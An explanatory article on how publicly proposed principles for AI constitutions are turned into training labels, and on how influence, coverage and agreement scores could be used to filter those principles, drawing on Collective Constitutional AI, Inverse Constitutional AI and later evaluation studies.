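# Using Influence Scores to Filter Publicly Proposed Principles for AI Constitutions

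## How public proposals become training labels for an AI

Constitutional AI is a method for training a language model on judgments that another language model makes by applying written principles. The developer usually writes this list of principles, called the "constitution". In a few projects, members of the public have proposed the principles and voted on them, producing a public constitution. Researchers can measure how a single principle affects the judgments, and a principle with wide public support may change them very little or move them away from what earlier annotators preferred. Whether such a principle should be removed depends partly on how a proposal submitted on a website comes to alter a model, and where in that process it can already be lost.

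### From a principle to a label

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The usual practice at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which paid annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and record which is better. Tens of thousands of these choices guide the model's training. Bai and colleagues kept the comparisons but had a model make the choices about harm.

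The training has two stages. In the first, a model that has learned only to be helpful answers prompts meant to provoke harmful output. The researchers ask it to criticise its answer using a principle, then rewrite the answer. They repeat this four times per prompt, picking a principle at random each time, and train a fresh model on the rewritten answers.

The labels come from the second stage, which runs like this for each prompt:

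1. The model from the first stage writes two answers, which form a response pair.
2. A program picks one of 16 principles at random. One of them asks for the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.
3. A separate model, the AI judge, receives the conversation, the principle and the two answers, marked (A) and (B), and has to complete the line "The answer is:".
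4. The program reads off the probability that the judge gives to each letter and stores it as the label.

Bai and colleagues found that these graded labels worked much better than simple choices between A and B, though picturing a label as a simple choice does little harm. They made 182,831 harmlessness labels this way, added 135,296 helpfulness comparisons from human annotators, and trained a preference model on both sets. The preference model scores any answer it is given, and reinforcement learning then pushes the assistant toward answers that score highly. In this stage, the assistant never trains on the text of a principle. A principle affects training only through the labels, so one that changes no labels has no effect on the preference model.

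Because the draw is random, each principle is used for a roughly equal share of the labels, here one in sixteen, or about 11,400. In a list of 75 principles, the share would be one in 75, and an idea that appeared in six of them would affect six times as many labels as an idea that appeared in one. Bai and colleagues found that mixing principles made the preference model more robust than using the same one throughout. But they called their own selection of principles "fairly ad hoc" and thought that a larger set of stakeholders should redo it.

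### The Collective Constitutional AI process

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that works on public input into AI, trained a language model on principles collected from the public. Constitutional AI appealed to CIP because the public can read written principles and contribute to them, which is hard with older training methods. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) give the fullest account in *Collective Constitutional AI*, and believe their model was the first to learn from collectively sourced principles. The project is still the usual example of this approach, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) presents the result as pointing toward a more democratic kind of alignment.

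A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults, a representative sample by age, gender, income and geography. Before anyone submitted a statement, two screening questions admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without the screen had brought in confused and off-topic submissions.

The participants used Polis, an open-source platform for online deliberation, where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own for others to vote on. The organisers supplied 21 initial statements, seven of them modelled on Anthropic's existing principles. Participants normally had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. In all, they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

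Moderation then removed about three quarters of the statements, leaving 275. CIP did this alone, using criteria that already existed, according to Anthropic's own account of the project, *Collective Constitutional AI*. Many of the removed statements were presumably duplicates, but neither account gives the number removed for each reason. The moderators tried to save statements where they could. For example, they rewrote "Never sexually harass" as "The AI should never sexually harass users" and accepted it.

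The irrelevance ground deserves a close look because it already involves technical judgment. Huang and colleagues give the example of "The AI should report illegal activity." The model had no means of reporting anything, and changing its constitution would not give it one. "The AI should be up to date with all current events" was rejected for a similar reason, since new knowledge requires new data. Anthropic also mentions statements about the product rather than values, and it lists a demand to bar people with criminal records from using the AI among those removed. In cases like the first two, the moderators predicted what training could achieve by reasoning about the statement rather than running an AI judge on it. Their predictions apply only to the system at hand, since a model with access to email could report a crime. Anthropic grants that reasonable people can disagree with these decisions.

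### Consensus, the cut-off and the final wording

To choose among the 275, the researchers ranked them by group-aware consensus, a score that is high only if every opinion group tends to agree with a statement. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, in *Polis*, describe how it works. Polis first turns the votes into a table of numbers (+1 for agree, −1 for disagree, 0 for pass) and reduces it to a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike sit close together. A clustering algorithm then divides the map into groups. In Anthropic's case it found two. The score of a statement $s$ is the product, over all groups $g$, of the probability that a member of the group agrees with it:

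$$GAC(s) = \prod_{g \in G} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Small and colleagues estimate each probability from the votes within the group:

$$P(\text{agree} \mid g, s) = \frac{1 + \text{agree votes}}{2 + \text{all votes}}$$

Adding 1 to the agreements and 2 to the votes makes the estimate one half when nobody has voted, and pulls it slightly toward one half when few people have. For example, with 36 agreements in 40 votes, the raw share is 0.90 and the estimate is 37/42, or 0.88. A "pass" counts as a vote but not as an agreement, so a group that is unsure lowers the score just as a group that disagrees does.

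Group-aware consensus protects small groups by multiplying together the agreement rates of all the groups. Suppose that nine tenths of the participants belong to one group, of whom 95 per cent agree with a statement, and that only 20 per cent of the remaining tenth agree. A plain count gives 87.5 per cent support, but group-aware consensus gives 0.95 × 0.20, or 0.19, a low score. The score also falls as the number of groups rises. If 85 per cent of each group agree, the score is 0.72 with two groups but 0.61 with three, so a threshold from one process means little in another with a different number of groups.

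The 275 statements had an average score of 0.64 and a median of 0.70, with a range from 0.04 to 0.96. Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, which put the effective threshold at 0.723, or about 85 per cent agreement in both groups. More than half of the statements fell below it. Some had little support in either group ("AI should be an ordained minister"). Others split the groups, including one that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare. But a statement with 84 per cent agreement in both groups would also have missed the cut, with a score of 0.706, despite its broad consensus.

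The number 95 comes from Anthropic's own constitution, the "Standard" one in the experiment, which had 58 principles containing 95 distinct ideas by the researchers' count. They had not modified their training algorithms and thought the algorithms were more likely to work on a list of similar length and density. They admit that there was no true reference point for the threshold. They also mention the alternative of keeping every statement at this stage and making the random draw favour those with higher consensus.

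Three people then independently grouped similar statements for merging and settled their differences by consensus. They reduced ten statements about objectivity and bias to four, for example, merging "The AI should be fair" into "The AI must be fair and impartial". Because principles were drawn at random, ten separate principles would have been used for two and a half times as many labels as four. Huang and colleagues did not want to give an idea extra weight just because several people had submitted it independently, although the Standard constitution uses the word "harmless" six times. Anthropic was less sure, and noted that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better.

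Last, the researchers reworded the statements as instructions to a judge, changing as little as they could. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Even light edits like this can change a statement's meaning. The rule against sexual harassment seems to have changed from a prohibition into a request for the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users", so the judge must choose one of two answers even if both are bad. The finished list, in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, has 75 principles. Some give a judge something definite to look for, such as the response least likely to be used for scams, while others use terms the judge must interpret, such as "most worthwhile" or "more convenient".

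Anthropic then trained one model on the public constitution and another on the Standard one, using the same prompts for both. It later called using the same prompts "likely a mistake", because some of the public principles may not have been relevant to them. The two models did equally well in tests of language and mathematics, and the public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard benchmark. But Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely a model followed its constitution, or of what each of the 75 principles contributed.

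### A further ground for removal

A statement could drop out of this process, or lose its separate existence, on any of these grounds:

| Stage | Ground | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation | Nonsense, or wording too poor to understand | CIP |
| Moderation | Hateful or offensive content | CIP |
| Moderation | Duplication of another statement | CIP |
| Moderation | Irrelevance, including behaviour that training could not deliver | CIP |
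| Selection | Low agreement overall, or in one opinion group | Participants' votes |
| Selection | A rank below the first 95 ideas | Votes for the order, researchers for the cut |
| Merging | Overlap with a similar statement | Three researchers |

None of these grounds for removing a principle is a measured effect on labels. Should such an effect become one? The two obvious measures are influence and agreement. Influence is the share of response pairs on which adding a principle changes the judge's label, and agreement is, roughly, how often the principle's verdicts match preference data from earlier paid annotators. Removing a principle for a low score on either would be a technical veto, in which developers or researchers use a measurement to overrule the voters who had included it.

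The 2023 precedent can support either side. CIP and Anthropic were already discarding public statements for technical reasons, so a defender of the new filter can say it would replace guesswork with evidence. But they removed irrelevant statements before anyone had ranked them by support, whereas a filter based on label scores would remove principles that had already won public support.

No public process of 2025 or 2026 seems to have used such a filter, so the debate is about a proposed use of existing tools. The nearest case is OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), in which about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked four candidate answers to each of a series of prompts. A reasoning model compared their rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, and proposed amendments where the two differed. It kept the amendments that, when applied by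 an AI ranker, brought the ranker's choices closer to the participants'. This method selects proposals by measured agreement, but a model wrote the proposals, and agreement was measured against the participants' own new rankings rather than older data from other people. OpenAI then set some changes aside in an internal review "based on principle or feasibility".

In *CoVal* (2026), by Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, members of the public in the same OpenAI study wrote criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt. Language models removed criteria that were unclear, self-contradictory or largely irrelevant, leaving about 15,000, including some that the researchers had supplied. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated and mutually compatible criteria per prompt. Hitzig and colleagues then tested whole sets of criteria against new human rankings, and people preferred the higher-scoring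 answer in a little over 60 per cent of comparisons. The researchers did not use the result to drop individual criteria.

In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) lean toward keeping more of the public's proposals. If people still disagree after deliberation, they would print the minority's wording beside the main text of the constitution and give it the same standing.

This kind of filter also needs separate items to score. Anthropic now writes the constitution for its mainline Claude models as continuous prose, where it is much less obvious what counts as one principle, so the proposal applies most directly to lists like the public one from 2023.

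## What influence, coverage and agreement scores measure

Researchers score the principles on such a list by giving an AI judge a fixed set of response pairs. To measure coverage and agreement, they ask the judge which response a given principle favours. To measure influence, they ask which response is better, once with the principle in the prompt and once without it. The same principle can score well on one test and badly on the other, so a filter's results depend heavily on which test its designers choose.

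### The three definitions

Take $N$ response pairs, each with a label $y_i$ (A or B) from the prior preference data. The judge reads principle $p$ and pair $i$ and returns a verdict $v_i(p)$, which is A, B or "not applicable" (N/A). Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, define coverage and agreement (which they call accuracy) as follows:

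$$\text{coverage}(p)=\frac{\#\{i: v_i(p)\neq \text{N/A}\}}{N} \qquad \text{agreement}(p)=\frac{\#\{i: v_i(p)=y_i\}}{\#\{i: v_i(p)\neq \text{N/A}\}}$$

Suppose a principle yields a verdict on 600 of 1,000 pairs, and 420 of those verdicts match the prior data. Its coverage is 60 per cent and its agreement is 70 per cent.

Clifford and colleagues count ties as "not applicable". A principle against helping scammers therefore gets no coverage from a pair of answers that refuse equally well, no matter how relevant the principle is to the prompt. Coverage depends on which answers researchers collected as well as on the principle.

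For influence, let $j_i(\varnothing)$ be the judge's label with no principle in the prompt and $j_i(p)$ its label with principle $p$ added:

$$\text{influence}(p)=\frac{\#\{i: j_i(p)\neq j_i(\varnothing)\}}{N}$$

This formula does not use the prior data, so measuring influence requires no human labels. The same calculation is called "predictive churn" elsewhere in machine learning, where it measures the share of predictions that change when an updated model replaces an old one.

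This count treats a label as a choice between A and B, but Bai and colleagues stored probabilities. A principle that moves the judge from 55 to 95 per cent in favour of A has no influence by the formula, even though it gives the preference model a very different label to learn from. With graded labels, the average size of the change in probability is the better measure.

A principle can score high on one measure and low on another. A judge could apply "Choose the more helpful response" to almost every pair but would mostly pick the answer it would have picked without the principle, so coverage would be close to 100 per cent and influence close to zero. "Choose the shortest response" might flip hundreds of labels, most of them away from the choices of annotators who liked long answers, so it would have high influence and low agreement.

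Agreement also needs a baseline, since verdicts made by tossing a coin would match about half of the labels. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

With labels split evenly between A and B, correcting for chance turns 70 per cent agreement into a kappa of 0.40. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 AI judges with human labels on MT-Bench, a standard set of answer pairs, and found that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge.

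Influence also differs from the "sensitivity" measured in the blog post *Constitutional sensitivities of LLM reward models*. A language model rewrote 200 poor answers to follow public principles from the 2023 project, and the score was the resulting change in the output of a reward model (another name for a preference model). Sensitivity measures whether a reward model already favours answers that follow a principle, while influence measures whether the text of the principle changes a judge's choice. One of the two principles with the largest effect on the reward model was "The AI should have good qualities", which would probably give a judge no new information.

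### Flips toward and away from the prior data

When a principle flips labels, it may also change how often the judge's labels match the prior data. Each pair has only two answers, so a flip either creates a match or destroys one. Let $T$ be the number of labels that flip toward the prior data and $F$ the number that flip away from it. Then

$$\text{influence}=\frac{T+F}{N} \qquad \text{change in match}=\frac{T-F}{N}$$

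Neither $T$ nor $F$ can be negative, so $T-F$ lies between $-(T+F)$ and $T+F$. The size of the change in match therefore never exceeds the influence, and equals it only if all the flips go the same way.

A principle with $N=1{,}000$, $T=20$ and $F=50$ has an influence of 70/1,000, or 7 per cent, and changes the match by −30/1,000, a fall of 3 percentage points. If the judge's labels matched the prior data on 700 pairs before, they now match on 670.

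Low influence thus limits both the good and the damage that a principle can do. A principle with an influence of 1 per cent cannot raise or lower match by more than one point. But a small change in match does not imply low influence, because $T$ and $F$ may both be large and cancel out. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two classifiers with accuracies of 90 and 91 per cent. They may disagree on only 1 per cent of cases, if the second corrects some of the first's errors and adds none, or on as many as 19 per cent, if they err on entirely different cases. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) concludes more generally that accuracy is not enough to infer churn.

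The direction of the flips can also be due to chance. If flips were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 50, in either direction, would occur less than once in a thousand trials. A split at least as uneven as 2 to 5 would occur about 45 per cent of the time, even though the proportions are the same. For a principle with very low influence, it therefore takes a great many pairs to tell whether it moves the judge toward the prior data or away from it.

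Agreement is a poor guide to the change in match, because it also counts verdicts that the judge would have reached without the principle. Return to the principle with 60 per cent coverage and 70 per cent agreement. Suppose that the judge, with this principle in its prompt, adopts the principle's verdict on all 600 covered pairs and keeps its old labels on the rest. Suppose also that its old labels had matched the prior data on 450 of the 600, or 75 per cent. Then

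$$\text{change in match}=\text{coverage}\times(\text{agreement}-\text{old match on covered pairs})$$

which comes to 0.60 × (0.70 − 0.75), or −0.03. This is the same fall of 3 points as before, and the same 20 and 50 flips could produce it. An agreement of 70 per cent looks respectable next to a coin toss, but the judge did better unaided. The formula is only as good as its assumption, of course. A real judge may ignore a principle that it has just declared applicable, or change its label on a pair where it had called the principle irrelevant.

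### One principle alone, or one among many

So far the comparison has been between one principle and none. A researcher could also remove one principle from the whole list and count the labels that change, which is called leave-one-out. The two methods can produce opposite results when principles overlap.

A third option is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. Imagine adding the principles to the judge's prompt one at a time, in some order, and recording how many more labels differ from the no-principle labels as each arrives. The Shapley value of a principle is the average of what it adds over all possible orders. For a list of $K$ principles,

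$$\phi(p)=\frac{1}{K!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(S_\pi\cup\{p\})-v(S_\pi)\big]$$

where $S_\pi$ is the set of principles that come before $p$ in order $\pi$, and $v(S)$ is the number of labels that the set $S$ changes.

Suppose two principles differ only in wording, and each drives the same 15 of 100 labels. If the judge has both in its prompt, removing either one changes nothing, because the other still produces the same 15 labels. Removing both flips those 15 labels. In the Shapley calculation, whichever principle comes first adds 15 and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a score of 7.5.

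| Method | First duplicate | Second duplicate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, against no principle | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Removed from the full list | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the 15 labels that the pair controls. The pattern also holds for larger groups. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves, for items of training data, that each member of a redundant group has a leave-one-out value of zero and a Shapley value equal to the group's value divided by its size. In *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026) duplicated every item in a small dataset. All the leave-one-out values fell to zero, but most of the Shapley values that had been non-zero stayed non-zero and informative.

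Filtering principles by acting on all the scores at once is risky. A developer who deletes every principle with a leave-one-out score of zero will delete both duplicates and lose the 15 labels. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with checklists, where an AI judge answers a series of yes/no checks and one "no" fails the output. In their worked example, either of two checks can be safely deleted on its own. If both are deleted, only one remaining check catches a flawed output, and because that check also fails a correct output, it looks like a candidate for deletion too. They conclude that researchers must recalculate the scores after every accepted change.

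Calculating exact Shapley values for 75 principles is normally impractical, because there are $2^{75}$ possible subsets, or nearly 40 billion trillion. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), who used Shapley values to value training data in *What is your data worth?*, estimate them from a random sample of orders. Asgari and colleagues calculate them exactly by splitting the credit for a failed output equally among the checks that failed it, which works because a fixed rule combines the answers. No such rule is known for a judge given 75 principles in one prompt. The judge's answers may also vary from run to run, and Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, point out that the usual guarantees for Shapley values assume a model that gives the same output each time. Finally, a principle that only undoes another's flips gets a negative Shapley value, even though it affects the judge.

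The judge in Bai and colleagues' training is given only one principle at a time, so a principle's influence is best measured by comparing the judge's labels under that principle alone with its labels under no principle. Dividing the result by the number of principles gives the effect on the training data as a whole. With the original 182,831 harmlessness labels and a list of 75 principles, each principle would produce about 2,440 labels. A principle with an influence of 7 per cent would flip about 170 of them, and a 3-point fall in match would mean about 73 fewer matches.

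Duplicate principles have leave-one-out scores of zero, but deleting one still affects this kind of training because it roughly halves the number of labels based on their shared idea. The zero would be correct only if the judge read the whole list of principles at once.

When a developer drops a principle from the random draw, the remaining principles label its share of the pairs. The effect of dropping it is the difference between its labels and the ones the remaining principles would produce, on average, for the same pairs. If most of them would flip the same labels, the influence score overstates how much the training data will change.

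### The noise floor

All of these counts assume that the judge would give the same labels if it were rerun on the same inputs, but language models often don't. The share of labels that change between identical runs is called the noise floor, and an influence score is hard to interpret without it. If reruns change 4 per cent of the labels, a principle with an influence of 4 per cent may have no effect.

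The size of the noise floor varies widely. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, ran two small OpenAI models 50 times on each of 29 deliberately close pairs. On average, 13.6 per cent of the runs went against the majority verdict for the pair. The medians were only 4 and 6 per cent, so most of the noise came from a minority of very close pairs. (Two single runs will disagree with each other more often than one run disagrees with the majority, since either run can be in the minority.) In *Rating Roulette* (2025), a Qwen 3 model gave the same judgment in all three runs on only 61.3 per cent of MT-Bench cases. Norman and colleagues set the sampling temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero and measured a test-retest reliability of at least 0.95 for Qwen 3 8B, where 1 is perfect. A noise floor measured with a different judge or different settings is therefore of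 little use. Coverage and agreement have noise floors too. When Clifford and colleagues reran the same models on the same principles, about one verdict in five was reversed.

Simply subtracting the noise floor from the influence is nearly right but can go badly wrong. Suppose that, on some pair, the judge picks answer A with probability $a$ when it has no principle and $b$ when it has one. The chances that two independent runs disagree are:

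- $a(1-b)+b(1-a)$ for one run without the principle and one with it
- $2a(1-a)$ for two runs without it
- $2b(1-b)$ for two runs with it

Subtract the average of the last two from the first, and what remains is $(a-b)^2$. This is zero if the principle has not shifted the judge at all, and positive otherwise. Averaged over all pairs, it gives a usable correction:

$$\text{net influence}=\text{observed influence}-\tfrac{1}{2}(\text{floor without principle}+\text{floor with principle})$$

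With an observed influence of 7 per cent and floors of 4 and 2 per cent, the net influence is 4 per cent, which is the observed figure minus the average of the two floors. Researchers need both floors because a principle can make an inconsistent judge consistent. If a judge chooses A half the time without the principle and always chooses A with it, the observed disagreement is 50 per cent. The floor is also 50 per cent without the principle, but zero with it. Subtracting only the first floor would give a net influence of zero, even though the principle clearly affected the judge's choices. Subtracting the average of both gives 25 per cent.

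Squaring shrinks small shifts, so a move from 50 to 60 per cent counts for only 1 per cent. A developer could instead run each prompt several times and compare the majority labels, but this is expensive. Yagubyan needed 11 runs on average for the majority to match the 50-run verdict with 95 per cent probability. If a developer can read the judge's probabilities directly, as Bai and colleagues did, most of the problem disappears.

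Noise distorts influence more than it distorts the change in match. Rerunning an unchanged judge does not change its expected match, so its random flips go toward the prior data as often as away from it. These flips inflate $T+F$ but cancel on average in $T-F$, so they make $T-F$ less precise but do not bias it.

A plain rerun may still set the floor too low, because adding a principle also changes the prompt's length and wording. In a test of only ten questions, Yagubyan rewrote the judge's prompt without changing its meaning, and the majority verdict changed in 25 per cent of cases. A stricter control would compare the principle with a filler instruction of similar length that favours neither answer. Norman and colleagues found two judges that were highly consistent across runs but strongly biased by the order of the answers, so rerunning them in the same order would not have revealed the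 bias. Presenting every pair in both orders, with and without the principle, controls for this.

### The filter in Inverse Constitutional AI

The clearest existing rule for discarding principles by score comes from Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*. As the name suggests, they run the usual process backwards, starting with a set of labels and looking for a short list of principles that would reproduce them. The method has five steps:

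1. A language model reads a response pair and its label, and proposes principles that might explain the choice.
2. A clustering algorithm groups similar proposals.
3. A program picks one principle at random from each group, which removes most duplicates.
4. A language model gives a verdict for every remaining principle on every pair: the first answer, the second, or not relevant.
5. A filter discards principles that do not help to reproduce the labels and those relevant to less than 10 per cent of the pairs. It ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect verdicts and keeps the top few.

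The ranking combines coverage and agreement in one number. A principle has $N \times \text{coverage} \times \text{agreement}$ correct verdicts and $N \times \text{coverage} \times (1-\text{agreement})$ incorrect ones, so

$$\text{correct}-\text{incorrect}=N\times\text{coverage}\times(2\times\text{agreement}-1)$$

Findeis and colleagues published both percentages for principles that might expose biases in human annotation. The table applies their default rule to five of these principles, using the 648 pairs in AlpacaEval, a public dataset of human preferences.

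| "Select the response that..." | Coverage | Agreement | Correct minus incorrect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| provides a numbered list format | 12.2% | 73.4% | +37 | Goes on to ranking |
| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 80.4% | 52.2% | +23 | Goes on to ranking |
| uses more formal language | 6.8% | 56.8% | +6 | Discarded, under 10% |
| presents ambiguous or non-committal language | 0.2% | 100.0% | +1 | Discarded, under 10% |
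| is more concise and structured | 98.6% | 47.4% | −33 | Discarded, more wrong than right |

The 10 per cent rule is meant to exclude principles too specific to generalise, such as the one in the fourth row, whose perfect agreement comes from a single pair. The third row is less clear-cut, with 25 correct verdicts out of 44. A principle with agreement barely above 50 per cent can still rank highly if it applies to almost every pair. On the 5,115 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous models, the principle favouring overly long answers had a coverage of 97.1 per cent and an agreement of 57.1 per cent. It ranked above the principle favouring numbered lists, which had higher agreement but less than half the coverage.

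Findeis and colleagues built the method to explain a dataset, including any bad habits of the people who labelled it, rather than to find values for an AI to follow. Nobody would propose "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" as such a value, but it is useful to them because it shows that annotators leaned toward long-winded answers. They also state that a principle can fit the labels without being the reason for them. For explaining a dataset, the testing and filtering steps are valuable. On artificial data made from three known rules, such as preferring cats over dogs, the selected principles reproduced 86.7 per cent of the labels, compared with 51.7 per cent when the researchers skipped both steps and chose principles at random.

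Applying the rule to a public constitution would change the rule's purpose. In Inverse Constitutional AI, a model that has already seen the labels writes the candidate principles and can easily write more, so discarding one does not override anyone. A public principle is proposed and voted for by people who may never have seen the dataset. Whether a mismatch with earlier annotators should count against it depends on how much authority those annotators should have, which cannot be determined from the formula.

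The ranking also has two technical weaknesses. It scores each principle separately, so near-duplicates can all score well. Clifford and colleagues found that it selected several versions of the same demand for specific details or examples, while a method that chose principles for their combined performance gave a more varied list with similar accuracy on new data. More seriously, the ranking does not measure influence, because it never compares a principle's verdicts with the labels the judge would give without the principle. The principle from the earlier example, with 420 correct verdicts and 180 incorrect ones, would score +240 and pass easily, even though adding it to the judge's prompt lowers the match with the prior data by 3 points.

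## What tests of individual principles have found

The tests closest to the proposed filter measure agreement rather than influence, and most of their principles did not come from the public. The largest test, reported in *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), scored 185 principles, including the 20 statements that participants in the 2023 vote agreed with most and the 20 they disagreed with most. The other 145 came mainly from Anthropic's constitution and from psychologists' surveys of human values. The test left out the finished public constitution because researchers had edited its wording.

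### How well single principles match human choices

A language model rewrote every statement in the form "Choose the response that...", and the researchers corrected about one in nine by hand. They then sampled 1,800 conversations from five datasets of human preferences. The datasets covered harmlessness, helpfulness and ordinary chat, and one used Reddit upvotes instead of paid annotators. For each principle and each conversation, Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, chose between two answers, giving 333,000 verdicts. Because the model had to answer A or B, every principle had 100 per cent coverage, including pairs to which it was irrelevant.

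Average agreement was 57.8 per cent, where chance would give 50. The top three principles all concerned the people close to the user, led by "helps the user take care of people they are close to" at 62.5 per cent. The bottom three were all prohibitions, against building a relationship with the user (51.1 per cent), offering medical advice (51.3) and giving financial advice (51.3).

With 1,800 pairs, the sampling error is about 2.3 percentage points either way, so the bottom three principles are indistinguishable from chance and the order among the top few means little. Oddly, principles about family scored highest on a mixture of Reddit questions and general chat. Llama-3-8B probably treated them as a request for the warmer or more helpful answer. Similarly, a principle about respecting traditional culture and religion reached 65.6 per cent on the helpfulness data, where few questions can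 have involved tradition.

Kyrychenko and colleagues did not report how often the judge matched people when given no principle. The closest substitute is their instruction to choose "the better answer", which matched people 68.5 per cent of the time on the helpfulness data, compared with 58.6 per cent for the average principle. If the judge matched people close to 68 per cent of the time without a principle, most principles reduced its agreement with people, although nearly all still did better than chance.

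In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) trained two reward models on Anthropic's harmlessness data, one of the datasets in C3AI. On pairs held back from training, each model matched only about 75 per cent of the human labels. This makes 100 per cent an unrealistic upper limit for a principle, so a score of 62 per cent is closer to the best achievable than it looks.

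The most useful comparison for a filter on public principles would be between the popular and unpopular statements, but the published results do not settle it. The appendix of C3AI lists the source and wording of all 185 principles but not their scores, and the text gives scores only for the highest and lowest. The only public statement among these is the one against financial advice, which scored badly and comes from the unpopular group. Two of Anthropic's own principles scored equally badly, so its unpopularity may not explain its score. Kyrychenko and colleagues also grouped principles with related patterns of verdicts into clusters and compared the clusters' agreement with people. That comparison cannot separate the popular statements from the unpopular ones either, because both are in the same cluster.

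Despite its name, the unpopular group also includes principles that annotators might find acceptable, such as supporting democracy, not helping users take revenge and not endorsing conspiracy theories.

The results on how principles are worded were clearer. Positive principles, which name something the answer should have, matched human choices more often than negative ones, which name something to avoid. The odds ratio was 1.27, which Kyrychenko and colleagues describe as "27% more likely" to match, but the gap is smaller in ordinary percentages. If negative principles matched 55 per cent of labels, positive ones would match about 61 per cent. Principles about actions also did slightly better than principles about character traits, by roughly one point.

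The researchers labelled existing principles as positive or negative and compared the two groups. Because the groups also differ in content, the comparison does not isolate the effect of wording. Anthropic's negative principles, for example, include several on medical, legal and financial caution and several on offending non-Western audiences. These may score low because few conversations raise such matters, and rewording them positively might not help.

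### How often principles apply, and what happens when they agree

Requiring a judge to choose between two answers under every principle hides how seldom many principles apply. Buyl and colleagues let the judge decline to choose. They used the 21 statements with which the organisers had opened the 2023 vote, which the public voted on but did not write. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, read each statement with a pair of answers and decided which answer followed it better. It could also answer that neither clearly did, or that the statement was irrelevant. The researchers ran every comparison in both orders and discarded the few whose result changed with the order. The pairs came from two safety datasets, with 2,354 from Anthropic's harmlessness data and 16,422 from PKU-SafeRLHF, which has separate human labels for helpfulness and safety.

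On both datasets, all 21 statements had coverage below 50 per cent, meaning that each favoured neither answer on more than half of the pairs. This was true even of broad statements such as "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible." Coverage also depends on the prompt. Clifford and colleagues told their judges to be decisive and to decline only if a principle truly could not apply, which raises coverage. A cut-off for coverage can therefore be interpreted only alongside the prompt that produced the scores.

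Buyl and colleagues then looked at all 21 verdicts on a pair together and sorted the pairs into three kinds:

- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours an answer, and none favours the other.
- **Conflict:** at least two principles favour different answers.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either answer.

Principles conflicted on 15 to 20 per cent of pairs, and the rest were cases of consensus or indifference. In one conflict, a user asked whether government officials face the same rules as everyone else after a traffic accident. GPT-4o judged that "support democracy" favoured a short answer that said yes and suggested checking the law, and that "be helpful" favoured a longer one, which added that officials may end up evaluating their own conduct. The human annotator preferred the short answer. Neither answer has much to do with democracy, which shows how loosely a judge can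 read a principle.

When the principles were in consensus, people still chose the other answer in 28.9 per cent of cases in Anthropic's data and 14.4 per cent in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary because no principle on the list supports them. That is harsh for some of the choices, since a consensus can consist of one principle that favours an answer and 20 that favour neither, and the annotator may have cared about something that is not on the list. GPT-4o may also have misread the principle.

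Carelessness by annotators explains some of the gap, but probably not most of it. A reward model trained on tens of thousands of labels should average out individual slips and keep the habits that annotators share. The two reward models that Buyl and colleagues trained on Anthropic's data opposed the consensus in about 22 per cent of cases, while the human annotators did so in 28.9 per cent. On PKU-SafeRLHF, they opposed it in about 13 per cent, barely below the human figure. So annotators seem to have departed from these principles in consistent ways, and a principle could lose agreement points on such pairs even if no other principle on the list opposed it.

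None of these studies reports an influence score, but this one allows a rough inference. When GPT-4o was asked which answer was better, with no principle in the prompt, it opposed the consensus in less than 1 per cent of the cases where it had a preference. The principles would therefore have almost no influence on its labels for such pairs, because it already picks the answer they favour. Buyl and colleagues treat the low rate as a bias, since GPT-4o had also supplied the verdicts for the principles. Other judges would leave the principles more room to change the labels. On Anthropic's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet opposed the same consensus in 9.3 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, in 15.6 per cent.

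Buyl and colleagues ranked principles by how annotators chose between them when they conflicted. For each pair of conflicting principles, they counted how often annotators sided with each one, then calculated a ranking from the counts, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results. On Anthropic's data, the principles against conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty ranked highest, while "be helpful", "be obedient" and "protect free speech" ranked lowest. This is expected, since Anthropic collected these particular labels to make models less harmful. No principle won or lost all of its conflicts.

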